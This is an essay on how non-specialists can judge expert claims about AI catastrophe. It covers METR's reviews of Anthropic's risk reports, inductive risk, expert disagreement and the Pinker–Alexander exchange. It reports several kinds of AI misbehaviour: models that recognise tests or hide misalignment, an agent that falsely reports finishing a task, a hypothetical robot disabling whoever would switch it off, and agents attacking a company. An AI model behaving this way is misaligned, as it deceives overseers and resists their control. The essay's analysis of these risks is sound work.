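In the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its argument that the risk of catastrophe was low on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for this second claim, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests, but says each one alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several fairly good reasons can together make a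 strong case, but only if they don't all share the same flaw. A model that knew when it was being tested could weaken more than one of Anthropic's reasons, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also thinks that if its models did have such a misalignment, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

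How long a "low" risk rating holds depends on the reason for it. A well-trained dog will probably still be safe next year, but if a dog is safe only because it is a puppy, its owner should start planning for next year now. Anthropic intends its models to become more capable, so a reassurance based on their limits gets weaker with each release.

The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No outsider could have found that out, so access mattered at least as much as expertise here. Even Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and none of the conclusions changed.

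A second team, which examined whether AI was speeding up AI research, had much better access, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

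Reviews from earlier in the year had reached similar results. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but warned that the model might have recognised some of the tests. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research, but said that the company's report did not adequately support it. All four reviews agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found problems with how the company reached it, which someone who read only the reviews' conclusions would miss.

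Anthropic also changed its description of the risk from "very low" to "low" between the February and August reports. Neither term comes with a number, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument helps explain why. But a reader with no technical training can ask what would have made Anthropic write "moderate", and who decided that "low" was low enough to proceed.

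## What moral and social questions can a technical assessment miss?

If Anthropic had published a number instead of the word "low", and METR had found that number exactly right, somebody would still have had to decide whether a risk of that size was worth taking. Knowing how to build AI doesn't help much with that decision. Critics of the expertise argument add that specialists miss facts other people know, and that a whole profession can fail to notice what its work does to society. They are right up to a point, but good values don't make anyone right about how AI works, and some critics think the people warning of extinction are the ones with the narrow view.

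### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make moral judgments even when doing their job properly. Evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or reject the hypothesis. Rudner compared checking a drug for a lethal amount of poison with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Anyone sensible would want much better evidence before passing the drug. Philosophers call the risk of either kind of error inductive risk.

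The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that scientists report probabilities, without accepting any hypothesis, and let politicians decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the claim that the probability is 2 percent. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas gave a better reason to think that probabilities already contain value judgments. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to see whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, had caused cancer, but counted different numbers of cancers. Some of the growths were hard to classify. If a pathologist wrongly calls a doubtful growth cancer, the government may restrict a chemical for no reason, and if she wrongly calls it harmless, people may die. She has to choose before anyone can calculate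 a probability, so a politician who relies on the probability also relies on her choice, usually without knowing it.

People who test AI models face similar choices. An agent that reports finishing a task it gave up on may have been deceptive or merely confused. A company that classifies every doubtful case as confusion will find less deception and estimate a lower risk, though nobody has falsified anything. The company could report how many cases were doubtful and what the result would be if it had classified them all as deception. A reader with no technical training could then see how much the choice affected the estimate.

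Moral and social values don't change the facts about a model. A person who dreads extinction can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before she calls a model safe, but her dread isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, just as an investor's hope that it is harmless isn't evidence that it is.

### Agreeing on 2 percent

Even if all the experts agree on a probability, they may disagree about what to do. Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a precaution would prevent the disaster but cause a loss of 1 unit, which could be a billion dollars or a month's delay. On average, the precaution prevents a loss equal to the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause, so it is worth taking if that product is greater than 1. An expert who puts the loss from the disaster at 200 units would favor the precaution, because 0.02 × 200 = 4. An expert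 who puts it at 20 units would oppose the precaution, because the product is only 0.4. The break-even point is a loss of 50 units.

Two experts who put the loss at 200 and 20 will therefore disagree about the precaution, and more research on how likely the disaster is won't necessarily make them agree. Part of their disagreement may be factual, and an epidemiologist can help estimate how many people would die. But even if they agree that everyone would die, one may count only the eight billion or so people alive today while the other also counts everyone who would have been born later, which could make the loss thousands of times larger. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to count those future people, and knowing how to train a language model doesn't help answer that question.

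The downside of the precaution is partly a matter of values too. A man whose daughter has an incurable disease may mind a year's delay in AI research far more than someone whose family is healthy. The example also assumes that the precaution removes all the risk. If it removed only half, the loss would have to exceed 100 to justify the precaution.

Multiplying a loss by its probability can mislead when the loss is enormous. If someone values humanity's whole future at a trillion units, a one in 100 billion chance of losing it is an expected loss of 10 units, which can still make a precaution look worthwhile. By this reasoning, almost any far-fetched story about extinction would justify almost any expense. Most people take that as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning, though they don't agree on what. So however large the possible loss, people who want costly precautions still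 need to give good grounds for thinking the danger is more than a bare possibility.

The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. Two projects might carry the same chance of the same loss, but in one the loss would fall on the investors who hope to profit, and in the other on strangers. The calculation gives the same result for both, though most people would see a moral difference. Consent matters as well. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. An AI company that accepts even a small chance of extinction does so on behalf of people who will never own its shares and may never have heard of it.

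Nobody could ask eight billion people for permission, however, and a rule that required it would forbid nearly everything. Airlines fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it. Stopping AI would also affect people who had no say, including patients whom a later system might have cured. Societies usually handle such decisions through elections, courts, regulators and compensation, none of which requires everyone affected to be an expert. Collins and Evans wanted to separate people's political rights in technical decisions from their expertise. The member of parliament has a right to vote on a bill about AI because people elected her, whether or not she knows how a sandbox works, but she still has a duty to find out what she is voting on.

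### What the sheep farmers knew

Collins and Evans explained their kinds of expertise using the case of the Cumbrian hill farmers, which comes from interviews by the sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues. According to *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the British hills, and scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists were confident that a three-week ban would be enough.

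They had a reasonable basis for this. Lambs excrete caesium quickly enough to halve its concentration about every 12 days, according to Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026). Samples of Cumbrian lamb had reached 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. At that rate of excretion, the level should have fallen to about 450 after three weeks.

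The calculation works only if the lambs stop eating caesium. Scientists expected that to happen soon, because caesium binds tightly to clay and plants can't take it up. But they had learned this from lowland clay soils, and the hills are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays available to roots. The lambs kept eating contaminated grass, and the contamination hardly fell. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom. By 1990 most of the farms in England and Wales were free of them, but the last restrictions stayed in force until June 2012.

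The farmers didn't know the soil chemistry either, but they knew about sheep. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until caesium levels fell. Hill farms have little valley grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep into plots spread with different amounts of the mineral bentonite, to test whether it would keep caesium out of the grass. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned it for the reasons the farmers had given.

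This is a good argument for asking farmers about sheep, but a weaker one for trusting laypeople over specialists. The most expensive mistake was about soil, and other specialists were better placed than the farmers to correct it. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known how caesium would behave and had warned the government at the time, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advice had ignored them. If they are right, the government could have avoided the mistake by listening to more kinds of scientist.

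The farmers thought much of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door. Scientists replied that they could tell the difference by comparing two radioactive forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. The ratio between them was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl but about ten to one in material from Sellafield. The scientists publicly cleared Sellafield, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including old weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers had been right to doubt the official story, but those who believed that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were also wrong. Many farmers said they were suspicious because of the secrecy after the 1957 fire, which was a sensible reason to distrust official statements but poor evidence of where the caesium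 came from.

Relations improved when the two groups worked together. Farmers helped the monitoring teams, discussed the readings with them, and came to trust scientists from a local institute who were open about what they didn't know. Farmers and their unions also kept asking how long the restrictions would last. Eventually the food safety agency commissioned a new assessment, which considered the radiation dose a person would get from eating the lamb, not only whether the meat was over a fixed limit. Even for people who ate a lot of it, the average dose was below a tenth of radiation experts' reference level. It took specialists to show that the restrictions were no longer necessary, but it helped that people without their training kept asking about them.

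AI companies can also overlook practical knowledge, as the scientists did when they fenced in the sheep. Suppose a company's safety case relies on an employee approving every risky action an agent proposes. A nurse who has worked on a ward where alarms sound all night could tell the company that people pay less attention after the first few hundred. She may have found the weakest part of the plan without knowing anything about neural networks. Her experience is less useful for judging the risks of a superintelligence, because nobody has worked with one as the farmers had worked with sheep.

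### What AI researchers value

A profession can also overlook things because of what it rewards. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. According to Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team examined more than 3,500 sentences. Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

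Researchers mostly praised their methods for technical merits. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that, according to an early version of the study, they valued performance in 87 percent of the papers. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common values. Researchers connected their project to a need in society in only 15 percent of the papers, and discussed how it might do harm in 1 percent.

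Researchers who don't mention social effects in a paper may still care about them, since a short article about a faster training method isn't a natural place to discuss unemployment. Birhane's team also chose papers from before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking researchers to write about the wider effects of their work. But the figures are evidence against assuming that the people who build a technology have thought most about its consequences. A researcher could have had a very successful career in those years without writing about them at all. That applies to extinction as much as to racial bias, so the profession's former calm about either isn't strong evidence that there was little to worry about.

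AI researchers are much more hopeful than other people. In 2025 the team at University College London that asked researchers to name their biggest worry also compared their views with those of the British public. More than half of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with only about one in eight members of the public. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar gap between about 1,000 American experts, whom it recruited through AI conferences, and more than 5,000 other adults:

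| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| The government won't regulate AI strictly enough | 56% | 58% |

The experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI. But they also expect to gain more from it, and the public may have noticed that. The survey can't separate these explanations. On jobs, neither group has the expertise of a labour economist. Among the experts, men were much more likely than women to think that AI will be good for the country, and a better understanding of AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The last row is the most useful for a government because it suggests that experts who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily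 want politicians to leave it alone.

Some of the gap between experts and the public may come from how they weigh risks against benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a survey in which 119 experts and about 1,100 members of the public rated dozens of things AI might do within ten years, including destroying humanity. In judging how good or bad each would be overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it about a third as much. So an expert and a layperson could agree completely about how risky and how useful an application is, and still disagree about whether they want it. Neither would be making a technical error, and more education about AI wouldn't necessarily resolve their disagreement.

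### Weizenbaum and the Pope

Some moral objections to AI don't depend on probabilities. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a person whose freedom is at stake should have a judge who knows from experience what it is to be human, and no amount of information would give a computer that experience.

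Neither better technology nor a benchmark can settle this argument, because Weizenbaum was willing to assume that the computer would do the job well. But his moral claim still needs defending. McCarthy, in his review, called the book moralistic and incoherent. The argument is also harder to accept when the alternative is no therapist at all, or two years in jail waiting for a hearing. Anyone who thinks a computer should never do these jobs should be able to explain why to the people who are waiting.

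Pope Leo XIV made a related argument fifty years later, when he spoke to AI scientists, including Stuart Russell, at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, as Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports. In the Italian text of the address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he says the decisive question is what AI should serve, not just what it can do. He would rather have a reliable system that serves people than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly predict or control. He also thinks decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control, and he repeats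 his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

When Pope Leo XIV launched his teaching document on AI in May, he said "We do not possess technical answers" and that the Church didn't want to displace people who have expertise, but he claimed "a wisdom concerning the human" (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). A member of the launch panel recalls in Durham University's *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026) that people had asked how equipped a pope is to comment on AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who also spoke at the launch, acknowledged that computer scientists alone cannot determine AI's ethical boundaries, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

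Olah is right, but it doesn't follow that a pope can determine them. Catholics have a special reason to listen to Leo XIV, while everyone else has to judge his arguments on their merits. Some are good, including his argument that AI systems should not have legal personhood because people harmed by one would have to confront "a faceless entity" instead of whoever was responsible. An atheist can accept that. His factual claim that these systems feel neither joy nor pain is less certain, since many philosophers and scientists regard the question as open, at least for future systems. His argument against legal personhood would still be worth considering if he turned out to be wrong about their feelings.

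He thinks the most urgent need is for institutions, especially international ones. In his view, we already know many of the right ethical principles but lack independent oversight, shared standards and ways for people to challenge decisions and get redress. Such institutions would partly address the problem of consent, since people could contest a risk they had never agreed to. He may be a little optimistic about the principles, though. An international regulator would still have to decide how much future generations count, and its members would probably disagree about that as much as philosophers do.

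### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some people who fear extinction from AI found the Pope's view too narrow. *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a complaint that the encyclical avoids existential risk. Critics on the other side argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial added that this talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, and Emily Bender later made a similar complaint about news coverage.

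Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this complaint into an explicit argument so that they could test it. According to the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It helps technology executives to dominate discussions of policy while they call for self-regulation.
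- It lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet.

If it has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was the cause, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives were prominent long before they were asked about extinction. The governor of California signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it were still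 getting funding. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the charge of distraction is "largely unsupported", but accepted that some distraction was possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might give priority to cleaning up training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Uuk, one of the people defending extinction warnings here, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issues them. The arguments still deserve an answer, but most of the evidence shows only that attention to present harms didn't fall. That attention might have grown faster if politicians and journalists had spent less time on extinction.

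Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, an experiment that showed more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about what readers worry about, but weaker evidence about how a parliamentary committee with time for three hearings or a charity with one grant to give would choose between risks. Readers may be able to take on a new worry without dropping another, but a hearing or grant devoted to one risk can't be used for a different one.

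Extinction warnings could be true even if they distract people from other problems. If AI might kill everyone in ten years, that danger should draw some attention away from other issues. Whether the distraction is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and what we could do about it, so critics who make this argument still have to address those questions. Their complaint is fair when a company responds to questions about its biased hiring software by talking about saving humanity.

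### When the facts are wrong

A defender of specialists can accept that values matter, that farmers know about sheep and that AI researchers overlook things, and still point out that moral insight doesn't correct a factual mistake. Even an official who cared deeply about the hill farmers in 1986 and wanted their consent to every measure would have told them that the restrictions would end in three weeks if he believed that caesium behaves the same way in peat as in clay.

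The same is true of the threshold example. At 2 percent, the precaution was worth taking against a loss of 200. If the real probability is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is only 0.2, and the precaution is no longer worth taking, even on the same moral view of the loss. Someone who has thought hard about what we owe to future generations needs the right probability as much as anyone else. The Pope's advisers have the same difficulty when they describe how AI works. New Daily Compass' *Magnifica humanitas, the thousand interpretations and a language barrier* mentions that AI experts have criticised the encyclical on technical points, and the Church has no special authority to answer them.

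Weizenbaum made a factual mistake of this kind in the same book. He opposed research on speech recognition partly because he expected the machines to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford them, and he thought governments would use them to listen to telephone calls. He was right to worry about surveillance, but computers became far cheaper than he expected. Because he was wrong about the price, his moral judgment left out benefits such as the live captions a deaf person can now read on an ordinary phone.

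## How can a non-specialist decide whom to believe?

Suppose the member of parliament who read Bostrom's book now turns to the specialists. Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have plenty. All three know far more about AI than she does, and she can't check most of what they tell her. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone in her position can ever have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. He thought that she sometimes can. She may not be able to follow an expert's reasons, but she can have reasons of her own for thinking that his are good. He listed five places to look for them:

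- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified people think of the experts' competence, including degrees and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

An expert's argument usually contains some claims that only other experts can check. But a novice can still watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly can't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that novices can easily mistake polish for knowledge, since well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly. Some philosophers think he was too hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that methods like his won't reliably get a novice from doubt to a better justified judgment.

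### Why ten experts can count as one

Goldman argues that when two experts disagree, asking more experts may not help, because they may all be repeating one another. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word.

He proved this with some simple probability. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing it. How far their agreement should move a novice depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

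P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The last bracket measures what the second expert adds. If he would follow the first just as often when H is false as when it is true, the bracket equals 1 and he adds nothing, whether he follows the first expert always or only 40 percent of the time.

Suppose our member of parliament thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an expert tells her that it is. He would say this 80 percent of the time if the system were dangerous and 40 percent of the time if it were safe. His warning therefore doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and she should now think the chance is 18 percent. If a second, equally good expert has tested the system separately and agrees, the odds double again and the chance rises to 31 percent. If the second expert has only read the first one's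 report and believed it, the chance stays at 18 percent.

Agreement between experts can count even when they don't work in isolation. A second expert might read the first one's report, look hard for mistakes and find none. His agreement is worth something as long as he would have been more likely to object if the first expert had been wrong.

Goldman thought that people who work in the same field very often get their opinions from the same few colleagues. A long list of AI researchers worried about extinction is therefore weaker evidence if many of them got the worry from the same two or three books. The same problem affects people who aren't worried. In his 2023 letter, Andrew Ng relied on Chris Manning for what most researchers think and on Marc Andreessen for the history of panics, so the three men's cases are not independent of each other.

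### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

Credentials can't settle the disagreement among Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun over existential risk from AI, because the three shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but he won it for early research on neural networks, not for judging what AI will do to the world.

Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but that doesn't settle the question either. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, and the three wrote a well-known review of deep learning together in 2015, so they have drawn on much of the same evidence for decades. Bengio's agreement with Hinton counts for more if he reached it independently. Bengio has said that ChatGPT and thinking about his grandson's future changed his mind. If so, he was not just copying Hinton, though Hinton was reacting to the same kind of system at about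 the same time.

A non-specialist can judge experts partly by their arguments. In October 2019, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell debated the danger from AI on Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio joined in. Russell made the usual argument that an AI could have a reason to resist being shut down. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that people would have to be very stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards, that they could add new restrictions whenever it misbehaved, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win.

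Both men had answers, so Goldman's test gives no clear winner. But a novice can learn from the exchange which claims to examine, and she can examine some of them herself. LeCun's first answer depends on AI companies being competent, which is not a claim about neural networks. Seven years later, he called the sandboxes at one of the leading companies "horribly designed". I don't see how he can say that and still rely on developers to include good safeguards.

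Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know whether the astronomers were right. LeCun said in a 2022 podcast interview that no language model, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. LeCun had underestimated AI, while Hinton's best-known forecast, about radiologists, overestimated it. These are their most famous predictions, but people remember them partly because they were wrong, and neither was about catastrophe.

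### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm?

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have been good at choosing which drugs to study, which would explain some of the gap, but anyone reading a company's study should still keep the gap in mind.

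Ng thinks alarm about AI is often self-interested. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that release open models, which anyone can download and run. He adds that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) adds ego as a motive, and says that alarmed insiders mostly want people to accept AI as inevitable, not to stop it.

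The claim that warnings about AI are marketing is a poor description of Hinton and Bengio. Both signed an October 2025 call for companies to halt their pursuit of superintelligence, which would be a strange way to sell it (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried ones keep resigning so that they can. This counts against a planned marketing campaign, but a company can also profit from alarm that it didn't plan. OpenAI probably got some free publicity when it announced in 2026 that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, although it also gave up whatever the model would have earned (Singal, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged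 AI-Commentary Cacophony*).

People who play down the risk from AI can have a financial interest in their view too. LeCun spent years at Meta, which gave away open models that strict safety rules might have banned, and his new company needs investors and freedom to build. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published a long attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complaining that it offers "vague theoretical arguments" and parables instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they say that critics accuse them of destroying the world. On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute relies on donations from people who are worried about AI, and the non-profit that Bengio founded to work on safer systems largely does too. *Living with Ignorance* discusses what a novice should do when every expert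 may be biased, and suggests that novices are usually in this situation.

Goldman's formula implies that if an executive would call his product dangerously powerful whether or not it was, his saying so should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. A listener who discovers that a warning was good for business is therefore entitled to ignore it and look elsewhere, but not to conclude, as people often do, that the danger is fake. The same goes for a founder who would call his product safe whether or not it was. Motives don't matter when a listener can check the argument for herself. For example, Barnett and his colleagues may be right that the book lacks evidence, and a reader can check by reading it.

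### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, neither of them an AI specialist, argued publicly at length about whether AI will kill everyone. Alexander writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. On 20 September he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Goldman's warning about polish supports Pinker, and the letters that followed served readers better than a debate would have, because readers could stop and check the claims.

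Pinker's letter makes these arguments, among others:

- Intelligence isn't a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
- Being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. The story of an AI that turns everyone into paperclips confuses the two, and assumes a system that madly pursues a single goal.
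- Talk of doom doesn't help with the dangers that worry him, which are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. Careful safety engineering does, along with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly.

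Alexander replied to the first argument within days, saying that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the improvement continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He thinks this requires no theory of what intelligence is. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A tall thin person and a short fat one may be hard to rank, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cited research finding that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. Similarly, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

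I think Alexander has the better argument here. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, and asks why it should do so just below human ability. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A model may be brilliant at mathematics, where it can check its own work, but testing its predictions about a pathogen can still take weeks because cells need time to grow. This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which everything happens very fast, although the model could still be dangerous.

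The reply already made to LeCun, that a system can seek power as a means to something else, also applies to Pinker's argument about dominance. His objection to the assumption that AI would be single-minded is stronger. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face risked their own tasks to help other agents, which supports him in one way, but they still attacked the company.

A reader who can't judge any of this can still compare predictions. Alexander quotes Pinker doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable. The 2022 dispute was about failures like one Gary Marcus had pointed out, that the models of the day couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and Pinker did not. Scott Aaronson, who took part, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*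 that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and his own side by its abilities. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and by the time Alexander wrote his letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander chose which of Pinker's predictions to quote, but Pinker's own admission suggests that the selection wasn't very unfair. Alexander deserves more trust on how capable AI would become, but that doesn't mean he is right about extinction, to which he has given probabilities between one in five and one in three. In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away. That is a little unfair, since the forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, not for the world to end, and their median dates were later. Still,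 anyone will soon be able to check how accurate the forecast's earlier steps were.

Pinker dismisses Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of their exchange. He has a point, but he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", which is also an estimate, and a vaguer one. Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Unlike Pinker, Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. But our member of parliament could vote for independent oversight without deciding which of them won the argument.

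### What patient disagreement looks like

Pinker and Alexander were arguing in front of an audience. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, reported in 2024, brought sceptics and worried people together without one. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the worried participants were all specialists. Over the project, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent.

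The institute checked several explanations for why the two groups stayed so far apart. Each group could describe the other's arguments well, so they had not simply failed to listen. Their expectations for the next few years did not differ much, and both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The sceptics expected change to be slow and people to adapt, and they thought anyone predicting extinction had to provide very strong evidence. The worried group thought that making something more intelligent than ourselves is so obviously risky that the burden of proof falls on those who say it is safe.

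The sceptics and the worried group were much closer over a longer period. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or widespread misery, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause one at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40. The sceptics were therefore much more concerned about AI than one would guess from their 0.12 percent estimate, and much of their scepticism was about whether disaster would come this century.

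The project had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how people in general respond to such arguments. But the institute also asked them what they would have to see by 2030 to change their minds, and a novice could usefully ask any pair of experts the same question. One of the best answers was a finding by an independent group such as METR that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A newspaper reader could learn whether that had happened. The institute calculated that knowing this would, on average, close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.
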